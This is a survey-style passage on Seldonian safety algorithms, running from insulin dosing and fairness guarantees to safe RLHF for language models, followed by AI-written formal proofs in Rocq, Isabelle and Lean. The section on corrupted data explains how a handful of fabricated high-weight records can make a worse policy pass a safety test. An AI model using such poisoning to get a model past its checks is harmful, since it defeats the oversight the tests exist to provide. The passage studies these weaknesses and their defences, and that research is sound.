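$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR}$$

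CF and CR must be set for each person. With blood glucose of 180, a target of 108, a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrates, CF = 12 and CR = 10, the dose is 6 + 6 = 12 units. If CR is too low, the person injects too much and blood glucose can fall dangerously.

The researchers used a simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal trials. The algorithm started with a physician's initial range for the two settings and could replace it with any of 27 narrower ranges. The constraint was that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, must not become more common than under the initial range, again with δ = 0.05. Because there were so few options, the algorithm could test all 27 on the same data without splitting it. It used a stricter limit of δ/28 for each bound to keep the chance of any error below about 5%.

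In 200 trials on one simulated adult, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the constraint against this often did when it had little data, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after a month of data and always did after about five months. When the researchers changed the constraint to forbid any increase in high blood sugar instead, none of the 27 options could both satisfy it and improve on the main objective, and the algorithm correctly returned No Solution Found every time.

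Violations also stayed well below 5% in tests on all ten of the simulator's adults. Thomas and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle and say that nobody should use these dosing rules on patients in their current form. The constraint is also relative to the physician's starting range, so if that range already causes frequent low blood sugar, an option that causes just as much would satisfy it.

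### Corrupted data

The safety test relies on accurate records. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas examined how few false records would defeat it. They studied algorithms that use importance sampling, which uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. A record gets more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to make the decisions in it. An attacker can exploit this by inventing a record with an excellent outcome and the greatest possible weight.

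Ozisik and Thomas added fake records to 1,500 genuine ones to make a dosing policy pass the test even though it was worse than the existing policy. This took 49 fake records with ordinary importance sampling, and only one with a variant that rescales the weights by their total. The numbers were the same in a simple navigation task. This is a worst case, since the attacker knows both policies and the details of the test, and random mistakes would rarely do so much damage.

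Their remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weight of any one record. In the dosing simulation, its strictest setting raised the number of fake records needed from one to 65 for the rescaled variant. The user must supply an upper limit on how many records are corrupt, which may be hard to know. A low cap also makes the algorithm more likely to keep the old policy.

Simpler safety tests are also vulnerable, though less so. If the bank with 2,000 held-out cases recorded 15 harmful outcomes as harmless, the observed average would fall from 0.08 to 0.0725, and the model that had failed the test would pass.

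### Partial feedback, changing populations and later effects

Brun and several of the same colleagues have extended the framework to settings the *Science* algorithms did not cover. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobinHood. A contextual bandit algorithm chooses an action based on the facts of a case and receives the result of that action only. RobinHood learns from a log of such decisions, and users can combine several fairness definitions or write their own. Metevier and colleagues tested it in a user study of an automated tutoring system, on German loan data and on ProPublica's data about repeat offenders.

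In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper, one reviewer objected to its calling RobinHood's solutions "fair", because the algorithm only guarantees that a model has certain statistical properties. The criticism applies to the whole framework, and resembles the objection that passing a fairness test can't settle what is fair. A more practical limit, which *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes, is that RobinHood's policy search method is hard to apply to large datasets with many variables.

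All of these guarantees apply only if the people a model is used on resemble those in its data. Suppose a model's average harm is 0.04 for younger applicants and 0.20 for older ones. If 20% of the applicants in the data are older, the overall average is 0.072, which is within the bank's limit of 0.10. If half of the applicants are older once the model is in use, the same model's average harm rises to 0.12, above the limit.

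Giguere, Metevier, Brun and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem, called demographic shift, in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Their Shifty algorithms use information from the user about how the make-up of the population may change. If the bank expected between 20% and 35% of applicants to be older, the safety test would have to allow for the worst mix in that range. The average for that mix is 0.096, before any margin for sampling error. In tests on university entrance exam data, Shifty's models stayed fair when the population shifted, unlike those from existing methods. Shifty does not cover changes within a group, such as older applicants becoming less able to repay in a recession.

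A decision can also look fair at first but do harm later. A loan to a person who can't repay it raises the approval rate for that person's group but may leave the borrower worse off. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2025), again including Brun, studied such delayed effects in *Beyond Prediction*. Their algorithm limits a model's later effects by learning from records of earlier decisions and what followed, so the user doesn't need a formula that links the two. They proved that it satisfies the constraints with high confidence and tested it on real data. It needs records of the later effects, which may take years to appear.

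Hoag, Kostas and colleagues (2023), including Brun, released the Seldonian Toolkit to make such methods usable outside research. It lets software engineers train models under safety and fairness requirements that experts in the field have defined. In their paper, they demonstrate the software but do not study whether engineers using it choose good constraints.

### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models. Thomas co-wrote the paper, but Brun did not. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Chittepu and colleagues trained one scoring model on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of harmfulness. Their algorithm then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping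 its average harm score below a limit, and runs a safety test on held-out prompts.

They tested it on three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and compared it with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also limits the average harm score but offers no statistical guarantee. GPT-4 compared the responses of one of their models with those of its Safe RLHF counterpart on 100 new prompts. It judged their model more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It also judged their model less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, a lead close to what chance could produce.

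To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times with δ = 0.1, and none of the 30 results broke the constraint. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be about 4%, so this is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But every candidate model was safe and passed the safety test, so the trials did not check whether the test would reject a harmful one.

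The guarantee applies to the average score from a learned model of harm, so many mild responses could offset a few very harmful ones. The meaning of the limit of zero is also unclear, because the harm model learns only from the difference between two responses' scores, and adding the same amount to every score would fit the training data equally well. Safe RLHF used extra terms to push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. They also assume that prompts stay the same after release, but acknowledge that users may reword harmful requests to evade detection.

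Many companies build products on language models that someone else trained. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which proposes a different way to control risk, argues that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate a third party's. This is true of the algorithm as a whole, since candidate selection requires the ability to train the model. The safety test alone could check a third party's model, because it works for any candidate chosen without the test data. If the model failed, the company could only reject it or ask the developer for another.

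## Using AI to write proofs that software is correct

A Seldonian algorithm only limits the probability that a model will break a constraint. For conventional code, such as a compiler or a sorting function, engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input. The patched version of med passed all six of its tests, but nobody could have proved it correct.

*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found bugs in every C compiler it tested, but none in the formally verified parts of one of them, CompCert. However, *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompCert needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code, and that companies ship almost no verified software. Brun and various colleagues have therefore worked since at least 2020 on proof synthesis,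 the automatic writing of proofs.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In Rocq, an engineer states a theorem about the code and writes a proof script, a list of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which consists of the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

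Emily First, whose doctoral work Brun supervised, gives a short example in *Automating the Formal Verification of Software* (2023). The theorem is that n + (m + p) = (n + m) + p for all whole numbers from 0 up. Rocq builds these numbers from 0 with a successor operation S, so S n means n + 1. Addition has two rules: 0 + m = m, and S n + m = S (n + m). The proof uses induction, which means proving that the theorem holds for n = 0 and that if it holds for n, it also holds for S n.

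| Tactic | Effect | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| intros | Takes arbitrary numbers n, m and p | n + (m + p) = (n + m) + p |
| induction n | Splits the goal into the case of 0 and the step from n to S n | 0 + (m + p) = (0 + m) + p, and S n + (m + p) = (S n + m) + p |
| reflexivity | Proves the first goal, whose two sides simplify to the same expression | S n + (m + p) = (S n + m) + p |
| simpl | Applies the rules of addition | S (n + (m + p)) = S ((n + m) + p) |
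| rewrite -> IHn | Uses the assumption, which Rocq names IHn, that the theorem holds for n | S ((n + m) + p) = S ((n + m) + p) |
| reflexivity | Proves the goal, whose two sides are now identical | None |

Because the proof assistant rejects every invalid proof, engineers can safely use a model that is often wrong. More attempts only add chances of finding a valid proof, whereas in program repair, generating more patches also makes it more likely that an overfitting patch passes the tests. Engineers still have to trust the assistant's checking code, which in Rocq is a small core. They must also check for placeholders, such as Isabelle's "sorry", that tell the assistant to skip a proof.

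### Searching one tactic at a time

A step-by-step tool uses a model trained on existing proofs to predict the next tactic. The tool starts with an empty script and gets several suggestions from the model. It runs each in Rocq and discards any that cause an error or leave the proof state unchanged. Each remaining suggestion starts a separate branch, and the tool repeats the process on the branches until one proves every goal or time runs out.

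In the example above, the model might suggest rewrite -> IHn straight after the first reflexivity. Rocq would return an error, because IHn is about n and the goal is still about S n. The tool would then try the model's next suggestion, which might be simpl.

With five suggestions at each step, a search ten steps deep could reach about 12 million proof states, so it matters a lot which tactics the tool tries first.

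TacTok, which First, Brun and Arjun Guha published in 2020, gives its model both the proof state and the part of the script already written. According to First, it proved 12.9% of 10,782 test theorems from CoqGym, a collection drawn from open-source Coq projects. ASTactic, an earlier tool by other researchers, uses only the proof state and proved 12.3%. Passport (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022) added the names of variables and theorems, which often hint at their meaning. It proved 29% more theorems than the best of the three tools it built on.

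A later tool, *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2024), guides its search by using reinforcement learning to estimate how close a partial proof is to completion. On theorems that both it and an earlier tool, Proverbot9001, could prove, QEDCartographer's proofs were 26% shorter and it found them 27% faster. *Rango* (Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues, 2024) looks up relevant theorems and their proofs to guide a large language model.

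### Combining models

TacTok proved only slightly more theorems than ASTactic, but it proved 264 that ASTactic could not. First and Brun (2022) built on this result in *Diversity-Driven Automated Formal Verification* with Diva, which combines 62 models. They varied the information each model learned from, as well as its training data and settings, so that different models would prove different theorems.

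In most uses of machine learning, combining models means weighing their answers against one another, and the majority answer can be wrong even when one model is right. Diva avoids this problem because Rocq identifies any correct proof. If one model can prove theorems 1 and 2 and another can prove 2 and 3, together they can prove all three. Adding a model takes more computing time but can't introduce a wrong result.

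Diva proved 21.7% of the CoqGym test theorems. Its best-known figure, 33.8%, is the share that either Diva or CoqHammer could prove. CoqHammer, which applies known facts with automated solvers but can't do induction, proved 26.6% by itself. CoqHammer, TacTok and ASTactic together had already proved 30.4%, so Diva added 364 theorems, or 3.4% of the test set. Many of the theorems are small steps toward a larger result, so the 33.8% does not mean that the tools could verify a third of the programs.

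Diva's models search separately, so their strengths can't be combined within a proof. If one model is good at induction and another at using earlier theorems, both may fail on a proof that needs both skills. In *ProofCoop* (Kaufman, First and colleagues, 2026), whose last author is Brun, the models work on the same proof. The table compares several ways of using the same five models on 11,911 CoqGym theorems. The average number of steps comes from a sample of 500.

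| Method | Theorems proved | Average steps per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 2,604 | 231 |
| Separate searches, as in Diva | 3,287 | 306 |
| Models vote on each tactic | 2,633 | 184 |
| Every model briefly attempts each new subgoal | 3,451 | 265 |
| Search tries suggestions from every model at each step | 3,937 | 709 |

The last method proved 33.0% of the theorems, or 36.0% together with CoqHammer, but needed more than twice as many steps as separate searches. The brief attempts at subgoals seem like the better choice, since they beat separate searches on both measures. Kaufman and colleagues used small models trained from scratch, so the models could not have already seen the test proofs, but it is still unclear how much large language models would gain from the same methods.

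### Baldur and whole proofs

*Baldur* (Emily First, Markus Rabe and colleagues, 2023), with Brun as last author, used a language model to write a whole proof at once for Isabelle to check. The team fine-tuned two versions of Google's Minerva, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on Isabelle proofs. For each theorem, Baldur samples 16 or 64 proofs from the model and counts the theorem as proved if Isabelle accepts any of them.

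One theorem in the test states that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and is more than a dozen lines long. Baldur generated a two-line proof that covers both cases with a special induction rule.

The researchers also tested two additions to the basic method. The first gives the model as context up to 50 statements that come just before the theorem in the same file, or as many as will fit. In the second, called repair, another model receives the theorem, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message, and attempts a new proof. The researchers trained this second model on the first model's failed proofs of the training theorems, each paired with the correct human proof.

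The PISA benchmark supplied 6,336 test theorems. Nearly two-thirds came from projects that their developers had classed as computer science, although Brun's homepage describes the theorems as mathematical.

| Version of Baldur | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, theorem only | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| 8 billion, with repair | 36.3% | Not reported |
| 8 billion, with context | 40.9% | 47.5% |
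| 62 billion, with context | 42.2% | 47.9% |

The comparison for repair is fair because the repair version made eight first attempts and then one repair of each. Repair beat fresh attempts only when the model was given the error message as well as the failed proof. Context helped more than repair, and much more than the larger model did, although the researchers lacked the resources to tune the larger model as carefully. They inspected five of the successes with context, and in three the model had copied and adapted a nearby proof.

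An earlier search method with a smaller language model had proved 39.0%, and took about six times as much AI hardware time as Baldur's 64 attempts. The strongest competing method, Thor, combines a language model, a search and Sledgehammer, Isabelle's counterpart to CoqHammer. It proved 57.0%, more than any single version of Baldur. Thor and the smaller Baldur model with context together proved 65.7%, so Baldur added 8.7 percentage points, or about 550 theorems, to Thor's result. First and colleagues warn that Minerva's original training data may have included some of the test proofs.

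### Cobblestone and partly correct proofs

Baldur's repair model rewrites an entire failed proof, even if most of it was sound. Cobblestone, which Brun helped develop, keeps the parts that work. It first tries CoqHammer on the theorem. If that fails, it asks a language model for four complete proofs and runs each in Rocq. Where a tactic fails, Cobblestone replaces it and the rest of that part with a temporary placeholder and checks the other parts. It then repeats the procedure on each unproved part. The final proof contains no placeholders, so Rocq can check it in full.

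Kasibatla and colleagues tested Cobblestone with GPT-4 on 100 theorems from CoqGym and 100 from each of three newer projects, which began after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized their proofs. PALM, in the table, is another tool based on a language model. They ran it 15 times per theorem so that it used about as much text from GPT-4 as Cobblestone did.

| Tool | CoqGym | coq-wigderson | PnVRocqLib | coq-bb5 |
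|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-4, 20 attempts | 25% | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| PALM | 52% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% |

With only 100 theorems in each set, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Cobblestone's advantage over GPT-4 alone is clearer, and much of it comes from CoqHammer. Without CoqHammer, the share of theorems Cobblestone proved in the CoqGym sample fell from 48% to 25%. Breaking a theorem into parts evidently helps because some parts are simple enough for CoqHammer to prove. A run cost $1.25 and took 14.7 minutes on average. When the researchers added versions of Cobblestone that received the outline of a proof or the relevant lemmas, the share of CoqGym theorems proved rose from 48% to 58%, which suggests that an engineer could usefully work with the tool.

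These percentages can't be compared across benchmarks. Baldur's 47.9% doesn't show that it was better than Diva, because the two worked on different theorems in different languages. PISA also splits its data by theorem, so a model may train on a test theorem's neighbors, while CoqGym keeps whole projects out of training. Even figures for the same benchmark can mislead. ASTactic's success rate on CoqGym is 12.3% according to First and 10.9% according to Kaufman and colleagues. Both count about 1,320 proved theorems but divide by different totals.

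### The 2026 roadmap and the problem of specifications

All of these tools start from a theorem that somebody has already written. Brun and four co-authors from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems propose to automate the steps before the proof as well. In their roadmap, an AI system would talk with users to work out what they want and turn the answers into a formal specification. It would then write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. People would judge whether the specification captures what they want. The researchers think this could happen in five to ten years.

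TiCoder, an existing tool they describe, shows how the conversation might work. Given a description of a function, it asks the user about particular cases, such as whether the input 1, 3, 2 should produce 3, 2, 1. Each answer clarifies something the description left vague. A failed proof could help in the same way, by producing an example where the code does not match the specification.

The roadmap also warns that automation can make software less trustworthy. Language models invent functions that don't exist, and people often accept incorrect code when a tool offers it, as Eladawy and colleagues found with deceptive patches. Brun and colleagues see formal proof as a remedy, but a proof only shows that the code meets its specification.

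For example, a full specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. If the engineer leaves out the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. This is a more basic form of the problem with overfitting patches, since even a proof that covers every input can't reveal a missing requirement.

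Having AI write the specification may make such errors harder to notice. If an AI system misinterprets a request, it can write the same mistake into both the specification and the code, and the proof will then succeed. A person still has to read the specification, which Brun and colleagues say can be almost as hard to validate as the code. They acknowledge that translating what people want into formal terms still relies heavily on human checking. They also point to a shortage of training data, since programmers write far more Python and Java than Rocq, Isabelle or Lean.

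In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that mathematicians accept a proof because other people have read, criticized and reused it, and that a mechanical proof of a program gets no such scrutiny. Brun and colleagues reply that specifications and counterexamples give people something precise to discuss, so formal tools can support human judgment. This reply is persuasive when the specification is short enough to read, but less so for a large system whose specification is thousands of lines long.

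### AI proving in late 2026

Baldur's scores are out of date. Its models could handle only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, including the theorem, its context and the proof. Current systems work as agents that can run a proof assistant, read its errors and revise a large project over days. Brun still works in the area, and in March 2026 began a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with Talia Ringer, a co-author of Baldur and Cobblestone, and the mathematician Emily Riehl.

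The most striking results are in mathematics. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes the platform on which Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents duplicated work and lost track of which results depended on which.

Nobody could check 13 million lines of Lean by reading them. People can trust the proof because Lean checked every step and the theorem's statement is short enough for experts to confirm that it means what was intended. Software rarely has such a short, settled statement to prove, and its proofs also depend on project-specific definitions and libraries that a model may never have seen. To test models on such proofs, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VeriSoftBench*, a benchmark of 500 Lean proof tasks from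 real verification projects. Most earlier Lean benchmarks came from mathematics.

In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a proof agent on Linux kernel modules and standard verification problems, and they describe the results as promising. They suggest pairing it with AI coding agents, which would write code for it to check, much like the proposal in the roadmap.

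On small programming tasks, AI can already do most of what the roadmap describes. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark for writing code with proofs. Given a correct specification, Claude proved an implementation correct for 87.5% of the problems. When it handled the whole process, it succeeded on 98.1% of the problems whose benchmark entries were consistent.

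The specifications were harder to score. The researchers judged 98.8% of Claude's arguably valid, but CLEVER's automatic check, which compares a specification with a reference version, accepted 81.3% on the part of the benchmark that was correct. The rest of the benchmark had to be set aside, which implies that some of this verification benchmark's reference specifications were wrong.
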